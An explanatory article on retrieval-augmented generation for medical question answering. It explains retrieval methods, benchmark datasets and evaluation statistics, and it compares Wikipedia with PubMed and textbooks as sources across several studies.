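# Does retrieved text help AI answer medical questions? Wikipedia compared with medical literature

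## How retrieved text reaches a model, and how its help is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers. Basing an answer on supplied text is called grounding. Developers of medical systems use RAG because guidelines and drug information change after a model's training ends, and because clinicians who receive the passages with the answer can check the answer against them. Whether grounding makes answers correct more often has to be tested, and so does the choice of collection. Some systems fetch from Wikipedia, and others from research abstracts, textbooks or clinical reviews written for professionals.

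Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training to help it predict text. These numbers encode facts from the training text, but nobody can inspect them to find where a particular fact came from, and correcting a fact usually takes more training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced RAG, calls this store parametric memory. It adds a second store, an index of Wikipedia passages, which people can inspect and replace.

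Putting passages in the prompt changes a model's input but not its parameters, so the model draws on both the passages and what it learned in training. The parameters can supply an answer that the passages lack. On a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. But a model that would have answered correctly from its parameters may give a wrong answer when the prompt includes a passage that is outdated or about another group of patients.

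### From documents to an answer

A RAG system has a corpus (the collection of texts), a retriever (the method that ranks passages by relevance to a question) and a reader (the model that answers). *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedRAG, a toolkit that lets users swap each part, and MIRAGE, a benchmark for comparing the combinations.

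A retrieval system first needs its documents divided into passages. Lewis and colleagues split every Wikipedia article into 100-word blocks, 21 million in all. MedRAG keeps each research abstract whole, turns each paragraph of a clinical review into a passage with its headings attached, and splits textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters. Passage length matters because a short passage can lose the sentence that restricts a dose to adults, while a long one takes up room in the prompt with irrelevant text.

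Next the retriever scores the passages. A long-established method, still in wide use, is BM25, which counts shared words. A passage D gets a score for a question Q by adding up one term for each word t of the question:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − β + β × L / Lavg))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lavg is the average passage length in the corpus. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. A common version is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) for a corpus of N passages, n of which contain the word. A word found in half of all passages therefore has no weight, while a drug name found in a few hundred has a great deal. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, makes each further occurrence of a word add less to the score. With k₁ = 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives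 a word 40% of its full weight and five give it 77%, and the total never exceeds 100%. The constant β (most texts write b), usually between 0.5 and 0.8, sets how strongly the formula penalises long passages, which have room for more words.

BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so it can't match "heart attack" in a question to "myocardial infarction" in a passage. Dense retrieval addresses this problem by comparing vectors. One neural network, the query encoder, turns the question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another turns each passage into a vector of the same length. The score is the similarity of the two vectors, often their dot product, q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ, or the cosine of the angle between them. Training adjusts the encoders until the vectors for questions lie close to the vectors for passages that answer them. Comparing a question with every vector in a large collection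 would be too slow (*Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval*, 2022), so systems compute the passage vectors in advance and search them with special indexes.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) found that, on general-knowledge questions, dense retrieval was 9 to 19 percentage points more likely than BM25 to place a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results. That advantage may not carry over to medicine, because a dense retriever depends on its training data, whereas BM25 needs no training. Of the retrievers in MedRAG, Contriever was trained on Wikipedia and web pages, SPECTER on scientific papers, and MedCPT on 255 million clicks in the search logs of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

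Since the methods fail on different questions, many systems merge their rankings. Their raw scores are on unrelated scales, so Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, used only the positions. A passage's fused score is the sum, over all retrievers, of

1 / (60 + rank)

A passage that one retriever ranks 1st and another ranks 30th scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.0275, while a passage that both rank 8th scores 2/68, or 0.0294. Without the 60 added to each rank, the first passage would have scored much higher than the second. The constant keeps one retriever's unusual ranking from deciding the order. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot experiment and found that the exact value mattered little.

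The system then gives the reader the k highest-ranked passages, where k is 32 by default in MedRAG. The passages come before the question in the prompt, which instructs the reader to reason step by step and then choose an option. The retriever gets the question without the answer options, because a doctor or patient with a real question has no list of four possible answers to search with. The same reader also answers the same question without passages, and its score there is the no-retrieval baseline. Prompt size limits how many passages the reader can use. At an average of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words) per passage, 32 passages fill some 7,000 tokens, and Llama 2, one of the readers that Xiong and colleagues tested, accepts only 4,096.

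These parts are still standard. In BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, most of the 2026 entries used several stages of retrieval, according to *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026). They combined BM25 with dense retrieval, and many added a re-ranker (a model that reorders the best candidates) or rewrote the question before searching.

### Exam questions and literature questions

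Five question sets recur throughout the research. The 7,663 questions in MIRAGE come from them, and *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a medical system, still uses versions of the same material.

| Question set | Full size | Part used in MIRAGE | Answer format | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | 12,723 | 1,273 | four options | exam |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | 4,183 | four options | exam |
| MMLU, six medical and biological subjects | part of a 57-subject test | 1,089 | four options | exam |
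| PubMedQA | 1,000 with expert labels | 500 | yes, no or maybe | literature |
| BioASQ | 6,009 by 2026 | 618 | yes or no | literature |

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of questions from real and mock medical licensing examinations. Most describe a patient at length. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The possible causes listed are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the right answer), lupus, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The text also mentions that the man has type 1 diabetes and that his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, so a retriever that matches words will fetch passages about both diseases. Another question describes a man with weakness and wasting on one side and asks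 what is most likely associated with the cause of his symptoms. The right answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1, and one of the wrong options is a viral infection. The description never names the disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, so the search must first link the symptoms to the diagnosis and then find the gene.

MedMCQA is larger and its questions are much shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected them from practice tests and entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training in India, covering 21 subjects, and used them for an early comparison of Wikipedia with PubMed. A typical question asks which drug is a selective COX-2 inhibitor and offers celecoxib (the correct answer), acetaminophen, ketorolac and aspirin. Researchers usually test on the 4,183 development questions because the answers to the official test set are not public.

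*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a general examination for language models. Medical researchers use six of its subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, human genetics, college medicine and college biology. In one anatomy question, the model must identify the embryological origin of the hyoid bone, a small bone in the neck. The correct answer is the second and third pharyngeal arches.

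Exam questions of this sort come with no source document and no label showing which passage answers them. A researcher can therefore check whether the final answer was right, but cannot easily tell whether the retriever or the reader caused a wrong one.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model is given the abstract without its conclusion, and the conclusion determines the correct answer. The answer to the statin question is yes, because 16% of patients on statins developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others. Of the 1,000 labelled questions, 55.2% have the answer yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a program that always answers yes scores about 55%. Each label records the conclusion of one study, which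 may differ from current medical opinion, so a model that relied on a larger, later trial with the opposite result would be marked wrong.

BioASQ questions start from an expert's own need for information. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the expert writes a question, searches PubMed, selects articles, marks every sentence or group of sentences that helps answer it, and writes the answer from those alone. Questions without a clear answer in the literature are excluded. One example asks whether CpG islands, stretches of DNA rich in a particular pair of bases, occur at the places where the copying of genes begins (yes). Other BioASQ questions call for a name, a list or a summary, but multiple-choice comparisons use only the yes/no ones. In the BioASQ competition, entrants answer once with whatever their systems retrieve and again with material that experts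 selected, which makes it possible to tell poor retrieval from poor use of the text.

To test retrieval, researchers remove the abstracts supplied with PubMedQA and BioASQ questions and make the system search for them. These questions were designed to have answers in PubMed, and if the corpus holds complete abstracts, the search may return the conclusion that the original PubMedQA task withheld. Higher scores with PubMed than with Wikipedia are therefore good evidence that a retriever can find a known paper, but much weaker evidence that PubMed is the better source for the questions clinicians and patients ask.

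### The four usual corpora

The sizes below are those in MedRAG.

| Corpus | Documents | Passages | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | general encyclopedia |
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | titles and abstracts of research articles |
| StatPearls | 9,330 | 301,200 | clinical reviews for use at the point of care |
| Textbooks | 18 | 125,800 | books for US medical students |

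Wikipedia is a general encyclopedia, while the other three sources are medical literature written for professionals. An abstract reports a single study, often of a narrow group of patients, and leaves out most of the article. A textbook chapter or StatPearls review states what its authors consider settled. Size is a poor guide to usefulness here, since most of Wikipedia has nothing to do with medicine, whereas candidates use the 18 textbooks to prepare for the US medical licensing exam.

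The textbooks are also the only corpus that anyone checked to see how many questions it could answer. For MedQA, two experts with medical degrees searched the books for evidence on 100 of the US questions and found enough to reach the right answer for 88. Even a perfect retriever and reader would therefore need other knowledge for about one question in eight. The sample is small, and experts who know the answer search differently from a program without it.

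### Fixed and broken answers

Retrieval can change a score in only two ways: by correcting answers that were wrong without it and by spoiling answers that were right. Let a be the reader's accuracy at the no-retrieval baseline, written as a fraction. Let f be the fixed share, the fraction of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and b the broken share, the fraction of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The wrong answers make up 1 − a of all questions and the right ones make up a, so

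net change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose, for illustration, that retrieved text corrects 25% of a reader's wrong answers (f = 0.25) and spoils 10% of its right ones (b = 0.10). A reader that starts at 53% accuracy gains 0.47 × 0.25, or 11.8 points, and loses 0.53 × 0.10, or 5.3 points, for a net gain of about 6 points. A reader that starts at 92% has only 8 points of errors to correct, so it gains 2.0 points and loses 9.2, for a net loss of about 7 points. The gains and losses cancel when the starting accuracy, a, equals f / (f + b), which is 71% here.

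The more accurate the reader already is, the larger the fixed share must be relative to the broken share for retrieval to help. At 53% accuracy, retrieval helps once the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than about 1.13 times the share of right answers it breaks. At 92%, the fixed share has to be more than 11.5 times as large. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gives some early support for this pattern. Of its ten models, only the smaller ones improved significantly with passages from Wikipedia.

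A strong model can still gain from retrieved text under this formula. The values of f and b depend on the reader and the passages, and they probably change as readers improve. A strong reader's remaining errors are harder to correct, which should lower f. A strong reader may also be better at ignoring useless passages, which would lower b. If b in the second example fell from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss of 7 points would become a gain of 1.

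The share of errors corrected and the share of right answers spoiled need to be reported together. With four options, a reader that dropped its own answer and picked at random would correct a quarter of its errors, the same f as in the example, but spoil three quarters of its right answers. Yet many studies publish only the accuracy before and after retrieval. A gain of 2 points on 1,000 questions may mean 20 corrected answers and none spoiled, or 120 corrected and 100 spoiled. A hospital would have reason to treat these two systems very differently, even though their scores are identical. Some recent work does count spoiled answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), which trains a small added memory to replace retrieval, reports that it spoils 21% fewer of the model's correct answers than a memory trained to imitate a retriever.

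### How much of a difference is noise

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error expresses how different. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is the usual 95% confidence interval. At 65% on the 1,273 questions of MedQA the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from about 62% to 68%. On the 500 questions of PubMedQA the same score has a standard error of 2.1 points. Xiong and colleagues print a ± figure beside each accuracy in MIRAGE, and it equals one standard error, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide as a quick look at their tables suggests.

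Comparing a reader with and without passages calls for the error of a difference. If the two runs had used different questions, the errors would combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). But they normally use the same questions, and then it is better to take the difference question by question. Questions that are easy for both runs, or too hard for both, drop out, and with them goes most of the noise that comes from having drawn an easy or a hard sample. Only the fixed and the broken answers remain. With F fixed and B broken answers among n questions,

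SE of the change = √(((F + B)/n − ((F − B)/n)²) / n)

For the reader that scores 65% on MedQA, with the same illustrative shares as before, retrieval fixes about 111 answers and breaks about 83, a gain of 2.2 points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the gain is 1.9 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to +5.9, which is compatible with no effect. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval that just excludes zero. Both calculations use the same answers, but the paired one needs a record of each answer, which a published table with only the two accuracies doesn't provide.

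Another source of chance is the model itself, which usually picks its words with some randomness and may answer the same question differently on a second try. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Some answers that look fixed or broken would therefore have changed even without passages in the prompt, and running the baseline twice shows how many. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging several answers to each question could let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

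MedRAG avoids the problem by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the reader always picks its most likely next word. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a reader that gives the right option a 51% probability and the wrong one 49% counts as fully right. If a passage reverses those probabilities, the same question counts as a broken answer.

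## Wikipedia against PubMed with small trained models

Pal and colleagues compared Wikipedia with PubMed in 2022 using small models of about 110 million parameters each, which had to be trained on example questions before they could answer any. The best model scored 47%. GPT-4 later scored 72.4% with no retrieved passages and only a few examples in its prompt, according to *BioMedLM* (2024). The 2022 scores are now outdated, but the experiment is still worth studying. PubMed helped and Wikipedia didn't, and there are several possible explanations for this difference.

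### The 2022 experiment

All four readers are versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, but they were trained on different text. The original BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books. BioBERT started from BERT and was trained further on PubMed abstracts and full articles. SciBERT was trained from scratch on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest in computer science. PubMedBERT was trained only on PubMed text.

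The reader processes the passage, the question and one answer option as a single string, scores the string for each option, and picks the option with the highest score. Pal and colleagues trained every reader on 182,822 mock exam questions three times: without passages, with one Wikipedia passage per question, and with one PubMed passage per question. This produced twelve trained models. They retrieved the Wikipedia passages with DPR, a dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues had built for general-knowledge questions, and the PubMed passages with PubMedBERT itself as the dense retriever.

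They tested on two real Indian entrance exams, with 6,150 test questions from one and 4,183 development questions from the other. The scores below are percentages, with the test score first.

| Reader | No passage | Wikipedia passage | PubMed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33 / 35 | 33 / 35 | 37 / 35 |
| BioBERT | 37 / 38 | 39 / 37 | 42 / 39 |
| SciBERT | 39 / 39 | 38 / 39 | 43 / 41 |
| PubMedBERT | 41 / 40 | 42 / 41 | 47 / 43 |

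PubMed raised every reader's score on the test questions by 4 to 6 points, while Wikipedia changed the scores by −1 to +2 points. On the development questions, the gains from PubMed were only 0 to 3 points.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The published accuracies don't allow a paired calculation, but if the scores are treated as separate samples, a difference has to exceed about 1.8 points on the test questions, or 2.1 on the development questions, to fall outside the 95% range. Where scores are printed as whole percentages, rounding can also make a difference look up to a point larger or smaller than it was.

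On the test questions, all four gains from PubMed are larger than chance would explain, and so are its leads of 3 to 5 points over Wikipedia. On the development questions, only PubMedBERT's 3-point gain is larger than chance would explain, and the unrounded gain might not be. PubMed's lead over Wikipedia on those questions is at most 2 points. The only apparent gain from Wikipedia is BioBERT's 2 points on the test questions, but BioBERT loses 1 point with Wikipedia on the development questions.

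The average gain from PubMed was 4.75 points on the test exam and 1.5 on the other. Pal and colleagues considered the test exam harder because its vocabulary is larger, but they did not explain why PubMed helped more there. The margins of error account only for the choice of questions. Retraining the same reader from a different random start can also change its score, and Pal and colleagues reported only one score for each condition.

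### Was it the source or the search?

Pal and colleagues attributed the result to how specialised the reader models and sources were, noting that accuracy fell as they became less specialised. They argued that most of the questions, which test postgraduate candidates on diagnosis, treatment and similar topics, require expert knowledge.

The table gives this idea fair support for the reader models. Without any passage, PubMedBERT beat BERT by 8 points on the test questions, a larger difference than adding any passage made. The models in between fit the idea less well, since SciBERT, whose training text includes computer science papers, did better than BioBERT.

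The evidence about the sources is weaker because the retriever changed along with the collection. DPR was trained to match questions with passages, but not medical ones. PubMedBERT was trained on medical text, but only to fill in missing words, which is poor preparation for finding passages that answer a question. Either could have been the worse retriever. Running both on both collections would have separated the effect of the source from the effect of the retriever.

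The model also received only one passage per question from either source, so a single bad match left it with nothing useful. Pal and colleagues cut PubMed passages at 250 tokens to save memory. Abstracts usually end with their conclusions, so the longer ones would have lost their most useful sentence, and PubMed might have done better without the cut.

Most importantly, nobody checked whether the passages were relevant. The reader gains nothing if Wikipedia lacks the answer or if DPR fails to fetch it. A reader trained on thousands of irrelevant passages can learn to ignore them, and it would then score about as well as a reader with no passages, which is consistent with the Wikipedia scores.

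The researchers read about 100 of PubMedBERT's wrong answers. They found that many of the questions involved diagnosis or treatment and required combining facts about several symptoms, diseases and drugs, which a single passage was unlikely to contain. Inadequate passages were another major cause of errors. The model also failed at arithmetic. For example, no medical source would have helped with a question that gives the mean blood glucose of a normally distributed sample as 86 mg/dL and asks what percentage of people are above 86. The answer is 50, and the model chose 34.

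Pal and colleagues did not count the errors from each cause or compare the errors made with Wikipedia to those made with PubMed. Some questions were also faulty. One in their appendix asks for the drug of choice for American trypanosomiasis and lists "Amphotericin" as three of its four options, but only one of the three counts as correct.

### Wikipedia passages that did help

A year later, *Generating multiple-choice questions for medical question answering with distractors and cue-masking* (Sileo, Uma and Moens, 2023) tested Wikipedia with a different search method. The reader was BioLinkBERT, which *LinkBERT* (2022) introduced as an improvement on earlier biomedical models such as PubMedBERT. Its developers trained it on PubMed abstracts together with the abstracts they cite. The base version is about the size of PubMedBERT.

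Sileo and colleagues took the articles listed by Wikipedia's medicine project, removed those about people and organisations, and searched the rest with BM25. They added the ten best passages to each question, but much of this text must have been cut because the reader model accepted only 256 tokens. The base model's accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 43.4% without passages to 49.1% with them, and a larger version's rose from 48.3% to 52.8%. They call these test scores, but the number of questions and the earlier results they compare with match the development set of 4,183 questions. The gains of 5.7 and 4.5 points are well outside the margin of error for that many questions, and larger than any gain from PubMed on the same questions in 2022.

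Sileo and colleagues also tried DPR and got worse results than with BM25. This is direct evidence that DPR was a poor choice for medical questions, so the search method is a likely reason Wikipedia failed in the earlier experiment. They published no figures for DPR, so how much worse it did is unknown.

Passages helped less when the reader had already been trained on similar text. Sileo and colleagues turned paragraphs from Wikipedia and two medical wikis into practice questions and trained the reader on them first. Passages then raised its score by 2.1 points, from 46.9% to 49.0%, apparently because training had already covered some of what the passages contained. Another version, first trained to predict disease names hidden in such paragraphs, fell from 47.8% to 44.5% when given passages from the same collection, found with the same search method.

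### Training the retriever and the reader together

BM25 and DPR are not trained on the exam questions. Training a retriever on these questions is difficult because they don't come with labels for relevant passages. Liévin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* with VOD, a method that trains the retriever and reader together using only the correct answers as labels.

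It starts from the probability that the whole system gives the correct answer a to a question q:

p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) × p(d | q)

The sum runs over all passages d. The reader computes p(a | d, q), the probability of the correct answer given that passage, and the retriever computes p(d | q), the probability of choosing the passage. The training objective is to maximize this sum.

Suppose there are only two passages. With passage A the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and with passage B only 0.3. If the retriever chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%, the overall probability of the correct answer is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. Choosing A 30% of the time would raise it to 0.27 + 0.21 = 0.48. Training therefore pushes the retriever towards A, although nobody has marked A as relevant.

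The collection that Liévin and colleagues used has 7.8 million passages, too many to run the reader on all of them for every question, so VOD samples a few. For each pairing of a question with an answer option, it keeps the 100 passages with the highest search scores and draws eight of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. At first the scores come from BM25, with extra weight on the words of the option so that the words of a long question don't outweigh them. After every 5,000 training steps, VOD searches again and adds the current retriever's score.

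This sampling favours some passages more than the retriever itself would. To correct for that, VOD gives each passage a weight,

w = p(a | d, q) × p(d | q) / r(d | a, q)

where r is the probability of sampling the passage. If sampling picks a passage twice as often as the retriever would, the division halves its weight. Averaged over many samples, w equals p(a | q). With only eight samples the average can be erratic, because one rarely sampled passage with a huge weight can dominate it.

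To keep training stable, Liévin and colleagues used the Rényi bound, a formula with an adjustable setting α:

L = 1 / (1 − α) × log(average of w^(1 − α))

When α is 0, L is log p(a | q), which training should increase. As α approaches 1, L approaches the average of log w, which is never higher than log p(a | q) and depends less on a single large weight. For example, if two equally likely passages have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, L is −0.69 at α = 0, −0.92 at α = 0.5 and −1.20 as α approaches 1.

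Training begins with α at 1, where the reader learns to answer from the sampled passages and the retriever learns only to imitate the sampling, which at this stage follows BM25. α falls to 0 over the first 5,000 steps, and the retriever increasingly learns to score passages higher if they make the correct answer more likely, as in the example with A and B. In a smaller test, lowering α gradually gave better accuracy than holding it at 0 or 1.

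One obstacle remains. To calculate p(d | q) exactly, the system would have to run the retriever on all 100 candidate passages at every step. VOD estimates it from the eight sampled passages instead. For each one it computes ζ, the exponential of the retriever's score divided by the exponential of the sampling score. It then replaces w with

v = p(a | d, q) × ζ(d) / Σ sⱼζ(dⱼ)

The sum covers the eight sampled passages, and the factors s correct for drawing them without replacement. The quantity that training finally maximises is

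L̂ = 1 / (1 − α) × log Σ sᵢvᵢ^(1 − α)

This estimate approaches the exact bound as the sample grows. With eight passages, it can be somewhat inaccurate and may exceed log p(a | q), which the exact bound never does.

To answer an exam question, the system draws eight passages for each of the four options, and the reader scores each option using that option's passages. Liévin and colleagues repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results. Their system therefore used far more text than the single passage in the 2022 comparison.

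### What VOD achieved

The retriever and the reader were both copies of BioLinkBERT, with 220 million parameters in total. The system scored 58.3% on the development questions of MedMCQA and 62.9% on the test questions. Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, scored 59.7% and 62.7% without retrieval. The same BioLinkBERT reader scored 51.6% and 55.3% with ordinary BM25 search over the same collection, so the trained retriever added 6.7 and 7.6 points.

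Liévin and colleagues also tested the retriever on its own, which Pal and colleagues had not done. They used 248 search queries about rare diseases, each with a known diagnosis, and a separate collection of disease articles. The retriever had been trained on questions with answer options attached, so they first used it to train a copy that needs only the query. The copy placed an article on the correct disease among its top 20 results for 58.1% of queries, compared with 48.4% for BM25. Combining the copy with BM25 raised this to 64.1%. The retriever had evidently learned something about relevance without being trained on relevance labels.

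The gain was smaller on the longer patient descriptions in MedQA. With training on MedQA alone, VOD scored 44.7%, compared with 40.4% for BM25. Training on MedMCQA first raised the score to 55.0%, so extra training questions helped more than the better retriever. Liévin and colleagues suspected that models of this size can't handle questions that need a lot of reasoning.

### How MedWiki was built

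VOD's passages all came from MedWiki, a subset of Wikipedia. Liévin and colleagues built it by searching Wikipedia for every answer option in MedMCQA and MedQA, including those in the test questions, and keeping the ten best articles for each option. MedWiki contains 293,600 articles, about 4.5% of the English Wikipedia.

This gave the system an advantage that a tool in real use would lack, because the tool's collection can't be built around questions that haven't been asked yet. The collection was likely to include an article about each option, if Wikipedia had one, and it left out most of the unhelpful pages that the retriever could have returned by mistake. It didn't reveal the answers, because the wrong options went through the same search as the right ones.

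The search also returned irrelevant passages, from both MedWiki and medical textbooks. One MedQA question describes a 40-year-old woman with insomnia, poor appetite and a sense of hopelessness, and asks for the best treatment (trazodone, according to the answer key). A keyword search of MedWiki returned a passage about Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, which quotes a joke about having trouble falling asleep. A search of the textbooks supplied with MedQA returned the case of a woman with sudden headaches, sweating and palpitations, both for this question and for one about a five-year-old girl with repeated vomiting.

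Liévin and colleagues compared these two collections using the same readers, the same BM25 search and three passages per option. On the MedQA test questions, averaged over three training runs, BioBERT scored 39.5% with the textbooks and 40.5% with MedWiki, while BioLinkBERT scored 41.1% and 42.3%. With 1,273 questions, the margin of error for a difference like these is nearly 4 points, so the result is a tie. Scanning errors left parts of the textbook text unreadable, and MedWiki had the advantage of the option search. This is still a fairer test of a source than the 2022 comparison, because the retriever did not change with the collection.

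### What follows about Wikipedia

In *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024), who later supplied MedWiki to prompted chat models, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Pal and colleagues. They compared VOD's 58.3% with the scores of the 2022 readers with PubMed and argued that exam questions require broad general knowledge, which extracts from specialised research papers may not provide. The idea is plausible, but a side-by-side look at the development scores shows that their comparison doesn't establish it.

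| Reader | Passages from | Retriever | Score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | none | none | 40% | Pal and colleagues |
| PubMedBERT | Wikipedia | DPR | 41% | Pal and colleagues |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed | PubMedBERT | 43% | Pal and colleagues |
| BioLinkBERT | none | none | 43.4% | Sileo and colleagues |
| BioLinkBERT | Wikipedia's medical articles | BM25 | 49.1% | Sileo and colleagues |
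| BioLinkBERT | MedWiki | BM25 | 51.6% | Liévin and colleagues |
| BioLinkBERT | MedWiki | trained with the reader | 58.3% | Liévin and colleagues |

BioLinkBERT without any passages did as well as PubMedBERT with PubMed, so the 15-point gap between VOD and the best 2022 system reflects a different reader as well as a different source. It also reflects more training, since VOD went through the MedMCQA questions about 26 times and the 2022 readers only five. VOD's full 58.3% can't count as evidence for retrieval either, because *BioMedLM* reports 57.3% on MedMCQA for a trained model with no passages. That model has 2.7 billion parameters, though, about twelve times as many as VOD.

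The comparisons within each study are more reliable. Sileo and colleagues found that Wikipedia passages added 5.7 points to the same reader's score, and Liévin and colleagues found that a better retriever added another 6.7 on an unchanged collection. Wikipedia therefore contains enough medical information to help a small reader with these exams, and its failure in 2022 is not good evidence that it was unsuitable. The way MedWiki's articles were selected can't explain the whole benefit, because Sileo and colleagues chose their articles by topic, without looking at the answer options.

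These results don't show that Wikipedia is better than PubMed. Neither Sileo and colleagues nor Liévin and colleagues tried their search methods on PubMed, where a well-chosen retriever might have produced equally large gains. In the one experiment that used both sources, scores were higher with PubMed, clearly on one exam and barely on the other, but each source had a different retriever.

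## What Wikipedia and the medical literature contain

The experiments with small models compared scores, but a score can't show why a passage failed to help. If the answer was missing from the collection, the system needs a different collection, but if the answer was there and never used, it needs a better search or a better reader.

### Four reasons a passage might not help

At least four explanations could account for Wikipedia passages adding little to a model's accuracy. Each makes predictions that researchers can check.

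| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Missing facts: Wikipedia lacks the answer | People who search Wikipedia by hand also fail, and a better retriever makes no difference |
| Prior knowledge: the model learned the answer in training | Passages help mainly with rare facts, and help most when the model's training text did not include Wikipedia |
| Failed search: Wikipedia has the answer, but the retriever returns something else | A better retriever raises the score on an unchanged collection |
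| Poor fit: the right passage arrives, but the reader has to work the answer out from it | Even hand-picked passages help little, while text that gives the answer outright helps a lot |

The same explanations apply to PubMed, but some are more likely there than others. Researchers summarizing a single study in an abstract have little reason to repeat what every doctor learned as a student. Missing facts and poor fit should therefore be more common with abstracts than with an encyclopedia, which is meant to set out settled knowledge. The search is also harder in one respect, because PubMed may hold thousands of abstracts on a common disease, only a few of which contain the fact needed to answer an exam question.

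Liévin and colleagues raised a reader model's score by changing only the retriever, so failed search explains at least part of Wikipedia's weak results.

The evidence is mixed on whether prior knowledge makes retrieved passages less useful. PubMedBERT was trained on PubMed alone, so PubMed passages should have helped it less than they helped the other readers. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, it gained the most from them on both exams, although its lead was small enough to be chance. A model of that size can evidently be trained on a fact without retaining it. But Sileo and colleagues found that passages added much less once a reader had been trained on questions made from similar text. Prior knowledge seems to matter when the model has retained the material, which is more likely with large models than with these small ones. The training text of large models usually includes Wikipedia,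 and often research abstracts too.

### How many questions the textbooks could answer

The most direct way to test for missing facts is to have people look for them. MedQA includes US questions and Chinese-language questions from mainland China and Taiwan. Jin and colleagues had two experts search the textbooks for the facts needed to answer 100 questions from each exam.

| Exam | Textbooks | Answerable from the books | Best system's accuracy in 2020 |
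|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18, in English | 88 of 100 | 36.7% |
| Taiwan | the same 18 | 87 of 100 | 42.0% |
| Mainland China | 33, in Chinese | 100 of 100 | 70.1% |

The US figure comes from a sample of 100 questions, so its 95% interval is about 82% to 94%. Even at 82%, the books would contain the evidence for more than twice as many questions as the best system got right. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Missing facts were therefore a minor problem with this collection. Jin and colleagues considered the retriever the bottleneck because it searched only once and couldn't use one finding to look for the next.

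One example question is about a man with pain on urination. The evidence for it comes from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Its passage on chlamydia describes patients who have white blood cells in the urine and a positive leukocyte esterase test. The question includes the same two results, so a search for them has a good chance of retrieving the passage.

The question about weakness and wasting, whose answer is a mutation in SOD1, needs three excerpts from the same book. Two describe the signs of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, including weakness on one side and overactive reflexes. The gene appears only in the third, which covers the inherited form of the disease. That excerpt shares almost no words with the patient's description, so a single search would probably miss it.

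Jin and colleagues checked only textbooks, so they didn't measure how many of the questions could be answered from Wikipedia or PubMed. The textbooks also had an advantage, since students use them to prepare for these exams.

### Disease terms in Wikipedia and PubMed

García del Valle, Lagunes García and colleagues (2018) compared the content of Wikipedia and the medical literature in *Evaluating Wikipedia as a source of information for disease understanding*. They wanted to find related diseases by their symptoms, and asked whether Wikipedia could replace medical papers, which are often behind a paywall.

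Researchers collected Wikipedia's disease articles in February 2018. For 1,407 of the diseases, they also collected up to 100 PubMed abstracts each, choosing papers indexed with that disease as a major topic. They then used MetaMap, a program that recognises medical terms in text, to list the symptoms, findings, tests and related diseases that each source mentioned.

Wikipedia yielded an average of 12.29 terms per disease and PubMed 9.66. The reported totals imply that MetaMap processed about 3,500 characters per disease from Wikipedia and about 66,000 from PubMed, so Wikipedia yielded more terms from roughly a nineteenth of the text. This matters for retrieval because a prompt has room for only a few passages, and one section of an encyclopedia article may cover as many symptoms as dozens of abstracts.

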